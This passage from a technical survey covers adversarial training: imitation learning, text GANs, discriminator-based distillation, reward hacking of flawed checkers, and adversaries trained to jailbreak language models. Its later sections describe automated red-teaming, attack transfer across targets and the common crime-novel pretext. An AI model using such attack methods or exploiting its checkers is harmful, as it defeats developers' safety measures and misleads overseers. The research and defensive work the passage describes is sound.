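*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the game to agents that learn from an expert's recorded behaviour. The simplest approach to such learning, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. It tends to need a lot of data, because a small error can lead the agent into a situation the expert never faced, where the next error is likely to be larger.

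In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the discriminator takes pairs of a situation and an action, and estimates whether each came from the expert or the learner. Because the learner produces its pairs by acting, the discriminator also scores the situations that the learner's own errors lead to. The learner then takes a policy-gradient step that limits how far its policy can move. With an ideal discriminator, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the learner's pairs is from that of the expert's.

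Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few recordings of the expert it had. On the hardest, a running humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of recordings they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. Although GAIL needed few recordings, it needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the expert with the true reward.

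GAIL's reward is the saturating form, −ln(1 − D), where D is the probability that the expert produced the state-action pair. This is positive at every step, so in a task that ends when the robot falls, the robot collects reward just by staying upright. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a teacher's movements, uses ln D − ln(1 − D), which is negative whenever the discriminator rates the behaviour as more likely the student's than the teacher's. *TAD* also trains the discriminator with labels of 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student, rather than 1 and 0. If the discriminator fits those labels perfectly, its output stays between 0.1 and 0.9, which keeps the reward between −2.2 and 2.2. The reward still measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether it succeeds at the task.

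### How the game fails

If the discriminator learns to separate real from generated texts too early, the generator has nothing to learn from. When no generated text matches a real one, a perfect discriminator gives every real text 1 and every generated text 0, so V is 0. V stays at 0 as the generator improves, until some of its texts match real ones. In practice the discriminator is imperfect and its scores still vary a little, but the variation may have little to do with quality. GRPO makes this harder to notice because it scales up even tiny differences within a group.

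The generator can also earn high rewards with very few distinct outputs. As with any fixed reward, the best strategy against a fixed discriminator is to repeat whichever text scores highest. Retraining the discriminator should lower the reward for that text. If one sentence makes up 0.1% of the real text and half of the generator's output, the ideal discriminator gives it a 0.002 probability of being real. But the generator can then switch to repeating another sentence, so the two networks may keep adjusting to each other without the output ever becoming varied. GAIL has a related problem when experts solve a task in several ways. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the learner blends their strategies into behaviour that no expert would show.

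### Text GANs against ordinary training

In the years after SeqGAN, many papers on text GANs reported better text than likelihood training produced. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that these comparisons had left out diversity. Any language model can trade diversity for quality by lowering its sampling temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. If a GAN writes better but more repetitive text than a likelihood-trained model, lowering the temperature of the likelihood-trained model might therefore achieve the same result.

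They therefore varied the temperature and compared the models on quality and diversity together. The likelihood-trained models beat the GANs over the whole range, and they were easier to train and needed less compute. GANs were supposed to fix exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real text and generating from the model's own output. Caccia and Larochelle concluded that exposure bias was less of a problem than the difficulty of training GANs.

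SeqGAN's oracle score also doesn't measure variety. A generator that only repeated the oracle's most probable sequence would get the best possible score. The poetry experts judged poems one at a time, so their ratings didn't measure variety either.

The later *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) dropped the likelihood pretraining and narrowed the gap with likelihood training, but did not close it. Its GAN did slightly better than a likelihood-trained model on one combined measure of quality and diversity, but another measure suggested that the likelihood-trained model was more diverse. The GAN's text was slightly more coherent as a whole but less coherent from word to word.

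### Learning from a teacher's answers

Researchers later revived the idea for large language models, with a different purpose. Developers often want a small model, the student, to learn from a commercial model, the teacher, that returns only text. The standard method is supervised training on the teacher's answers. *SODA* (2026) describes this method as simple, stable and widely used, but it gives the student no feedback on its own answers.

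Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator to provide that feedback. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts the discriminator as a copy of the student with an added output for a score, S. It sees the teacher's answer and the student's answer to the same prompt, and minimises

loss = −ln logistic( S(teacher) − S(student) )

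The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which had answered about 200,000 prompts. The student and discriminator first warmed up for one epoch (a full pass through the data), in which the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers and the discriminator learned to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. They then trained adversarially for two epochs, in which the student wrote eight answers per prompt and was trained with GRPO on the discriminator's scores.

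GPT-4o then compared the students' answers on held-out prompts with its own reference answers, so that 50 means parity. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student (Qwen2.5) | Before training | Supervised imitation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Human raters also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons. But some of the gain may come from length, because language-model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. On these prompts, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. An ideal discriminator would have penalised answers so much longer than the teacher's.

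The best evidence for retraining the discriminator is a run in which Chi and colleagues froze it. Training collapsed after about 300 steps, with the student exploiting the frozen discriminator by giving answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The normal version, which retrains the discriminator, showed no such collapse over thousands of steps.

Other variations show that the balance between student and discriminator matters. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.7 without its own warm-up and 49.0, slightly below supervised imitation, without the discriminator's. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a larger discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Replacing the pairwise loss with the original GAN's real-or-fake classification lowered it to 47.9.

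A successor from Meta addresses what the discriminator forgets. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the ideal score under the pairwise loss is

S(x) = ln( teacher's probability of x / student's probability of x ) + a constant for each prompt

The student's probability enters the score as −ln π(x), the same whole-text entropy bonus that makes proportional sampling work. In principle, an up-to-date discriminator therefore rewards variety without a separate novelty term. But the score also changes whenever the student changes. If the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse, the ideal scores differ by ln 16, or 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time, training the discriminator on an equal mix of their answers and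 the current student's reduces the difference to 2.01.

Ma and colleagues therefore drew half of each discriminator batch from a store of 4,096 recent comparisons. The student still trained only on fresh answers. Across two students and three judges, this raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, and scores improved in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. In one run, the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance fell from six to one.

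Their tables also provide an independent check on GAD. Its average advantage over supervised imitation ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and judge. This supports the original finding that GAD does better, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

### Learning to reason from expert answers

A discriminator can also replace an answer checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes *RARO*, a system in which one language model is both the policy and the critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it reasons about that answer and an expert's, then either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

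In the mathematics tasks, the critic receives 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward only when the critic's chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. A policy as good as the expert can therefore get a steady 0.6. Without ties, its rewards would be 0 or 1 at random, and it would learn nothing from them.

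The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tasks, and for poems the share that GPT-5 preferred to the original human poem.

| Task and model size | Supervised imitation | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers), 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker exists |

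RARO nearly matched training with a checker on the puzzle but not on general mathematics, where recognising a correct answer can be as hard as finding one. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with a checker, and on the puzzle it also needed more steps.

To see which parts mattered, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepMath model, which had reached 41.3% accuracy. Half of the critic's comparisons normally come from a store of all past answers. Without that store, accuracy fell to 35.4%, as the policy cycled through old tricks that the critic could no longer detect. Without written reasoning, the critic always output a tie, and accuracy was 35.9%. When the critic judged answers one at a time instead of comparing them, accuracy was 36.9%. Removing the tie option or using two separate models lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 1.9 points, not much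 more than the sampling error of about 1.9, so the evidence that those two parts matter is weaker. Even with every part in place, the rewards oscillated during the poetry training.

### Adding a discriminator to a checker

Where a checker does exist, a discriminator can cover what the checker misses, such as a program that passes its tests but needlessly rewrites the original. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the checker's result by the discriminator's score. An answer that fails the check earns 0, and one that passes earns D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it.

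Using D itself as the reward for a correct answer keeps every correct answer above every wrong one, which gets 0. If the reward had been ln D, a correct answer with a 10% chance of being human would have received −2.3, and training would have taught the model to give wrong answers instead.

On bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as human ones, while a model trained on the tests alone rewrote whole functions. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with little cheating, but a model trained on the checker alone ended up exploiting it. The human examples helped because exploits look unlike anything a person would submit.

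For bug fixes, Damani and colleagues also remove the model's reasoning from the discriminator's input, since the human examples have none and the discriminator could otherwise identify the model's fixes by that difference alone. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) uses the two signals in separate stages. It trains a model that handles images and text, first against a pair of discriminators and then with a checker.

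### What changed after 2016

SeqGAN's generator was a small recurrent network trained on about 10,000 to 16,000 short texts, depending on the task. The new generators are pretrained language models that already produce fluent text, so their output overlaps with the real examples from the start. The discriminators are also language models, and they receive the prompt along with the text. In GAD and RARO, they compare two answers to the same prompt instead of classifying an isolated text as real or generated.

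GRPO also makes a strong discriminator less of a problem. In Ma and colleagues' GAD run, the student improved even though the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. The student can learn without fooling the discriminator, as long as the scores correctly rank its own eight answers. GRPO compares whole answers, so it doesn't need SeqGAN's sampled completions, but it gives every token in an answer the same credit.

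Repetition matters less for these tasks, because a user who asks a question usually wants one good answer. Chi and colleagues present the narrower range of outputs as a strength. In a toy experiment, their student concentrated on the teacher's outputs it could reproduce well, while a student trained by supervised imitation spread its probability over all of them.

The objection from 2018 still applies to part of the evidence. Chi and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8, and the supervised student might have scored better at a lower one. Ma and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which is the low-temperature limit, and GAD kept an advantage, though sometimes a tiny one. Both teams rated only one answer per prompt, so they couldn't tell whether a student had become repetitive. Damani and colleagues compared 200 stories per method and found that adding the discriminator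 made them substantially more diverse than training on a quality judge alone. The share of stories preferred to human ones also rose from 2% to 22%.

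## Adversaries that fit only the current target model

An adversary can treat a frozen target as part of its environment. Training then searches for the policy that scores highest against that one target, which game theory calls a best response. Other models don't affect the adversary's average reward, so an attack that works 90% of the time on this target and never on any other model earns more than one that works 80% of the time on every model.

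A high success rate still proves that this target has a weakness, provided the judge is right. It sets a lower limit on the target's exploitability, which is how much better an ideal opponent could do against the target than against a perfect player. A low rate proves less, because another training run might find a weakness that this one missed. A developer can conclude little from either result about a different model or the next version of this one.

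### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that a best response can look strange. They took robots that other researchers had trained for simulated two-player contests, froze one player, and used PPO to train a new opponent against it. The only reward came at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The new opponent trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its victim.

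In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way. Unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the effect, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

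A similar attack worked better on some victims than on others. In a sumo contest, where a player that falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two victims from other training runs, the adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents mostly fixed this, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the time. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, this time by tripping the runner. These new adversaries also beat the original runner.

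Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, fitted the adversary even more closely to its victim by training a second network to imitate the victim. This network helped the adversary predict the victim's actions in situations it had rarely seen. They report higher win rates in the same robot contests. Retraining victims against these adversaries also made them more resistant to adversaries trained with other algorithms, so an attack fitted closely to one victim can still be useful as training data.

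### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

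The first adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a simple rule against passing too early.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched version, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. Against the unpatched program, it won 72% of 50 games even at ten million visits. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Amateurs could still beat it, so it had learned to beat KataGo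 without learning to play Go well.

The adversary trained first against an early version of KataGo, then against later ones. By the end, its attack worked against the latest version and one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against the version it had started with.

The adversary also did poorly against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and used the same idea to beat Leela Zero. Other people later beat ELF OpenGo and several more programs that way. Many programs shared the weakness, but the adversary exploited it in a way that was fitted to KataGo, partly because its search kept predicting KataGo's moves even against other opponents. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that another model is safe from the underlying attack.

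*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer to see whether KataGo's convolutional design caused the vulnerability. The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with the defender's visits in brackets where they matter.

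| Defence | Existing adversaries | Adversary trained against the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence did well against old adversaries but failed against a new one, though the defences did make attacks harder. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the 65% in the top row fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the nine-round defender, using less than 5% of the defender's computing budget. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

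Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. They looked nearly the same to people and were equally easy for them to stop, but the programs had not learned the general idea. Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent that plays as it does.

### Transfer between language models

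The results for language models look better. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained AdvGRPO's adversaries against GPT-4.1, then tested them on three models not used in training. The table shows the share of HarmBench goals the adversaries achieved.

| Adversary | GPT-4.1 (training target) | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one message | 69.5% | 64.0% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
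| 7 billion, conversation | 84.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 78.5% |
| 14 billion, one message | 79.5% | 67.5% | 61.0% | 68.5% |
| 14 billion, conversation | 91.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% |

On average, success rates fell by 10 to 14 percentage points when the single-message adversaries moved to a new target, and by 4 to 6 points for the conversational ones. A conversational adversary can adjust to an unfamiliar target because it reads each reply before writing its next message. But it also gets up to five chances per conversation, which would keep its success rate high even if it didn't adjust.

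These numbers don't show how much of the improvement from training transferred, because the paper has no results for untrained adversaries on the three new targets. Before training, the larger conversational adversary achieved 60% of the goals against GPT-4.1. If it had started at, say, 75% against Llama, training would have added 31 points on GPT-4.1 but only 13.5 on Llama.

To compare training targets, Padmakumar and colleagues trained their Qwen3-8B adversary against Qwen3-8B itself, Gemma-3-12b or Mixtral-8x22B, and tested the resulting adversaries on Qwen and Gemma. On the training goals, adversaries transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen. The adversary that did best in validation had trained against Gemma.

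The ranking changed on new goals, such as producing malware or code that imports non-existent packages. The Gemma-trained adversary averaged 29% success and the best Qwen-trained one 38%, compared with 21% for the untrained model. A developer who chose an adversary by its success on the training goals would have picked one that did worse on the new goals. Similarly, three passes through the data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier.

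Letting the target model grade its own replies generally worked better than using Qwen3-8B as the judge for every target. Changing the target therefore often changed the judge as well, so the target may not explain the whole difference in results. The tests on new goals used rule-based detectors instead of a language model, so the gains there are less likely to come from fooling the training judge. Some of those goals had a success rate of zero for every adversary, because the automatically written instructions had drifted from what the detector checked for.

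### Why narrow attacks can transfer

AdvGRPO's adversaries transferred well even though nearly all their attacks began with a pretext about a thriller or crime novel. A single attack can work on many models if they share a weakness. The ring attack in Go is just as narrow, and people have used it against at least five programs. Varied attacks can still fail to transfer if they all depend on quirks of one model.

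Language models may well share weaknesses, because they learn from similar text and their developers train them to refuse in similar ways while still helping people write fiction. The adversary also starts out as a language model, and the KL penalty keeps its attacks close to ordinary prose. An attack like this that works on one model has a fair chance of working on another. The Go adversary started from random weights and had no such constraint, which may help explain why a person could use its strategy against other programs more successfully than it could.

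The training target's strength may also affect how well attacks transfer. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they chose GPT-4.1 because a relatively strong target produced more transferable attacks, but they don't publish the comparison. This is probably because almost any attack on a weak target succeeds and earns reward, including many that a better-defended model would refuse. But strength can't be the whole explanation, since the adversary that beat the latest KataGo failed against a much earlier and weaker version.

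Wallace and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen target and found that good transfer is not guaranteed for language models either. Tava didn't test the attacks from the frozen-target run on a second model, so how well they transfer is unknown.

### Cross-play tables

Testing every adversary against every target measures the problem. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues did this for agents that had learned together. They trained the same pair of players several times from different random seeds, then matched players from different runs. Scores should change little with a new partner if the players have learned general skills, but they drop if the players have adapted to each other's habits.

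The same method works for adversaries. Suppose a developer trains three adversaries, each against a different target. The table below gives invented success rates for them, with an untrained adversary in the bottom row.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary 1 | **80%** | 30% | 20% |
| Adversary 2 | 40% | **70%** | 25% |
| Adversary 3 | 65% | 60% | **75%** |
| Untrained | 35% | 25% | 10% |

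The diagonal, in bold, averages D = 75%. The six other results for trained adversaries average O = 40%. The proportional loss is

(D − O) / D = (75 − 40) / 75 = 47%

so an adversary that meets an unfamiliar target loses nearly half its success. Even this makes transfer look better than it is. The untrained adversary averages 23%, so training added 52 points on the diagonal but only 17 elsewhere, and about a third of the improvement carried over.

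The rows and columns are more informative than the overall loss. Adversary 3 averages 62.5% success against targets it didn't train on, compared with 25% for adversary 1. Target 3 is the hardest for adversaries trained on other targets, which succeed only 22.5% of the time. In this example, the adversary trained against the hardest target transfers best, which matches what Bullwinkel and colleagues report. But with one run per target, adversary 3 might have had a lucky seed. A real test needs several adversaries for each target, with the same goals and the same judge in every cell.

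When the targets are successive versions of one model, an adversary's average success rate across them can hide a pattern. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, each adversary could typically beat its own target and earlier ones, while each defender could typically beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. For a developer about to release a new version, the results that matter are those of old adversaries against new targets. A low success rate there is the least reassuring kind, because in Go each new defender lost to a newly trained adversary.

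If the target has been learning too, an adversary may succeed least often against the target it trained with. Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame's adversary on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. It succeeded 55.6% of the time against the original model and 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's version, but only 11.3% against the version that AdvGame had trained. That version had learned to resist attacks written as readable prompts, and two other methods that write such prompts succeeded against it 10% of the time or less. A method that searches for effective strings of tokens still succeeded 25.3% of the time.

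An adversary's success against every victim can also be misleading. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which two agents earn rewards by collecting coins. An unrestricted adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by refusing to collect any coins. This attack transferred perfectly but revealed nothing about the victims. When the researchers ruled out such sabotage, the adversary cut one victim's reward from 240 to 4.6 by exploiting its reliance on other agents passing it clockwise. This is a real weakness of the kind that agents develop by training with only one partner.

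The training settings can also distort the comparison. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defended agents, each against adversaries trained with 432 combinations of settings. The researchers listed the strongest 5% of combinations (about 22) for each defence and found little overlap between the lists. If a developer tunes the settings on one target and reuses them for the others, those others may look safer than they are.

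### Training against more than one target

The most direct remedy is to reward success against several targets at once. Suppose an adversary can choose among three types of attack.

| Attack | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 10% | 10% | 38% | 10% |
| Y | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Z | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training against target 1 alone favours X. Rewarding the average success rate across targets favours Y, even though Y never works on target 3. Only a reward based on the lowest success rate favours Z, but early in training that reward is zero whenever one target resists every attack, so the adversary has little to learn from. A developer could start by rewarding the average and shift towards the lowest rate later.

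Sending every attack to three targets triples the number of replies and verdicts. With Tava's batch size of 1,536 attacks, that means 4,608 of each. Sending each attack to one randomly chosen target avoids this increase, but with GRPO all the attacks in a group should go to the same target. Otherwise, an attack can get a positive advantage just because it was sent to the weakest target.

Earlier versions of a target are convenient extra opponents because the developer already has them. If each version is a small adapter on a shared model, storing them takes little space. Training against a random mix of old and new versions would also discourage the forgetting seen in Go, where the adversary lost its ability to beat the version it first trained against. But old versions of one model may share its blind spots. The robots that Gleave and colleagues defeated had trained against random old versions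 of their opponents, but this had not prepared them for an opponent lying on the floor.

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, gives theoretical support for training against stored opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each respond only to the other's latest move cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. In fictitious play, each player instead responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. In finite two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing each move a third of the time. However, the proof requires exact best responses, and reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones.

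Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that chooses the mixture more carefully. It keeps a collection of policies for each side and repeats three steps: fill in the cross-play table, calculate an equilibrium mixture for each side, and train a new policy against the other side's mixture. If the game is zero-sum, then in the equilibrium for the three trained adversaries in the cross-play example, the targets' side uses target 1 in 29% of games and target 2 in 71%. The next adversary would train against that mixture.

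Target 3 gets no weight because adversary 3 already beats it 75% of the time and the other two targets do better against that adversary. This makes sense for a player trying to win the game, but a developer who wants to find target 3's weaknesses, perhaps because it is the one going into production, would have to give it some weight.

With ten policies on each side, the table has 100 cells, and 200 attacks per cell would take 20,000 attacks. The twenty training runs that produce the policies take more computing than these attacks. Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to train adversaries as to train defenders, which limited how many attacks their final program was exposed to.

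League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, trains a population of agents in parallel. Some try to beat all the others, while agents called exploiters only look for weaknesses in the current best agents. Frozen copies of past agents stay in the league as opponents. Wang and colleagues suggest that PSRO and leagues may be more robust than self-play but note that they need more compute. Neither they nor Tseng and colleagues tried these methods on Go.

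Language-model developers have mostly used scaled-down versions, such as RL-Hammer's second, weaker target and Yin and colleagues' series of increasingly robust targets. They have used these mainly to help the adversary get its first successes. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites a game-theoretic framework for red teaming language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a varied pool of targets could improve transfer, but they haven't tested this.

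A developer who trains an adversary against a pool of target models should keep at least one target out of the pool, preferably from a different model family. An adversary can learn attacks that work only on the five models in a pool, just as it can with a single model, and its success against those five wouldn't reveal the problem. Keeping one judge out of the reward serves the same purpose.

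## Training the adversary and the target model together

In Go, each repaired program lost to a newly trained adversary. Co-training repeats this cycle of attack and repair within a single run. The target learns from the adversary's latest attacks while the adversary learns from the target's latest responses, so neither trains against a fixed opponent. Developers hope the target will end up with few exploitable weaknesses.

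### Equilibrium and cycling

In a two-player game, each player's payoff depends on both players' policies. Call the adversary's policy A, the target's policy T, and their payoffs u_A and u_T. The pair (A*, T*) is a Nash equilibrium if

u_A(A*, T*) ≥ u_A(A, T*) for every A, and u_T(A*, T*) ≥ u_T(A*, T) for every T

A developer wants a target with the best possible worst case, meaning that no other target would score higher against its own most dangerous adversary. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium target also has this property.

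But training follows gradients, and a gradient only shows how to do better against the opponent's current policy. The game f = xy shows why this may not lead to the equilibrium. One player sets x and tries to lower f, while the other sets y and tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because if either number is nonzero, the player who controls the other number can gain by moving. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

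x ← x − 0.1y and y ← y + 0.1x

If both players move at once, x² + y² grows by 1% per step, so after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far from the solution as when they started. If they take turns, with y responding to the new value of x, x² + y² − 0.1xy never changes. Players who start at x = 1 and y = 0 circle the solution at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03, completing a lap about every 63 steps. A smaller step size slows the players down but doesn't bring them closer to the solution.

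Averaging the players' positions over time can help. When the players take turns, their average position is 0.19 from the solution after 100 steps and at most about 0.02 after 1,000. Averaging doesn't help players who move simultaneously, because their spiral grows faster than the average can cancel it. Their average is 1.4 away after 1,000 steps. A moving average, which gives older positions less weight, is less effective. If it keeps 95% of its old value at each step, it circles the solution at a little under half the players' distance.

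Averaging a network's weights also differs from fictitious play, which averages its behaviour. If one model refuses fictional pretexts and another refuses role play, a model with their averaged weights might refuse both or neither.

Pulling each player towards a fixed point works more directly. In the xy game, adding a pull towards zero with a strength of 0.1 brings the players to 61% of their starting distance from zero after 100 simultaneous updates. The KL penalty works similarly, but it pulls towards the reference model, so it also moves the solution.

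The comparison with language models is limited because the best reply to an attack doesn't depend on how often the adversary sends it. A target that learned and remembered the right reply to every attack wouldn't need to cycle. Cycling is possible because one set of weights produces all the replies, so training on current attacks can make the target's replies to old ones worse. The adversary can then return to the old attacks. Cai and colleagues saw something similar when their critic had no store of old answers.

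### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues use a single set of weights for both the adversary and the target, with instructions that specify which role the model plays. The adversary rewrites only half of the seed prompts, so the target also receives plain requests. They train the model with REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that uses PPO's clipping but no critic.

The algorithm normalises the adversary's and the target's advantages separately. Suppose the winner of each round gets 2 points and the loser −2, and the adversary wins a quarter of the rounds. If the algorithm normalised all the rewards together, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 2, so the adversary would get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Since the adversary loses three times as often as it wins, training would mostly make its outputs less likely and the target's more likely. With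 separate normalisation, the adversary gets +1.73 for a win and −0.58 for a loss, which average to 0 over the batch. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

Their theorem that the target is safe at equilibrium assumes that the target receives −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal and at least 0 for any other safe reply.

The reward used in training only partly fits these assumptions. If its harm and refusal terms are worth one point each, the target gets 2 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for refusing a benign one, so refusing never scores below 0. But a harmful reply to a benign request also scores 0, losing a point for the harm and gaining one for not refusing, so a score of at least 0 no longer guarantees a safe reply.

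The proof does work if the fallback is to refuse harmful requests and safely answer benign ones, which always scores the maximum of 2. If the model can behave that way, every equilibrium must score 2 on every prompt, which rules out harmful replies. But the guarantee then assumes that the model can recognise every disguised harmful request, which is a much stronger assumption than that it can refuse.

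The judge must also be right, because an equilibrium target has no reason to avoid a harmful reply that the judge wrongly passes.

Actual training fell short of the guarantee. During training, nearly 100% of the target's replies were harmless, but most of the prompts came from its own adversary. Afterwards, 37% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts still worked on the 14-billion-parameter target. The proof assumes the adversary can send any prompt, but the trained adversary wrote only a small part of the prompts people might try.

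The next table separates the effect of the adversary from that of ordinary safety training. The models in the "target only" rows were trained with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Rehearsal means supervised training on 30,000 answers that the original model gave to ordinary requests. The benign requests are harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. The chat score is a length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4-class model.

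| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Benign requests answered | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
| Target only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5 |
| Both roles | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Target only, with rehearsal | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5 |
| Both roles, with rehearsal | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1 |

Without rehearsal, training both roles made the target much safer than training the target alone. With rehearsal, which the final system uses, the advantage is narrower. For each of the four models that already had ordinary safety training, training both roles beat training the target alone by 4.5 to 13.3 percentage points on WildJailbreak but did slightly worse on DAN. The seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so the gain is largest on the test closest to the training data. Training both roles also gave the target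 50% more examples, which may account for some of the difference.

Sharing weights between the adversary and the target saves memory, and co-training without rehearsal took only 44% to 48% longer than training the target alone. But behavior from one role can carry over to the other. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack in 25% of sampled attempts, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Paulus and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a target, because someone could prompt it to write them after release. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend blocking the attack instructions and monitoring the model's output.

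### AdvGame: separate models and averaged weights

AdvGame updates an adversary and a target model at every training step. Both start from Qwen2.5-7B in the main experiment. For each seed, the adversary writes two attacks, and the target writes two replies to each attack that is faithful to the seed. A judge picks the better reply to each attack, and a preference loss makes the target more likely to write that reply. The judge then compares the two attacks using only the better replies, so the adversary in effect trains against a slightly improved target.

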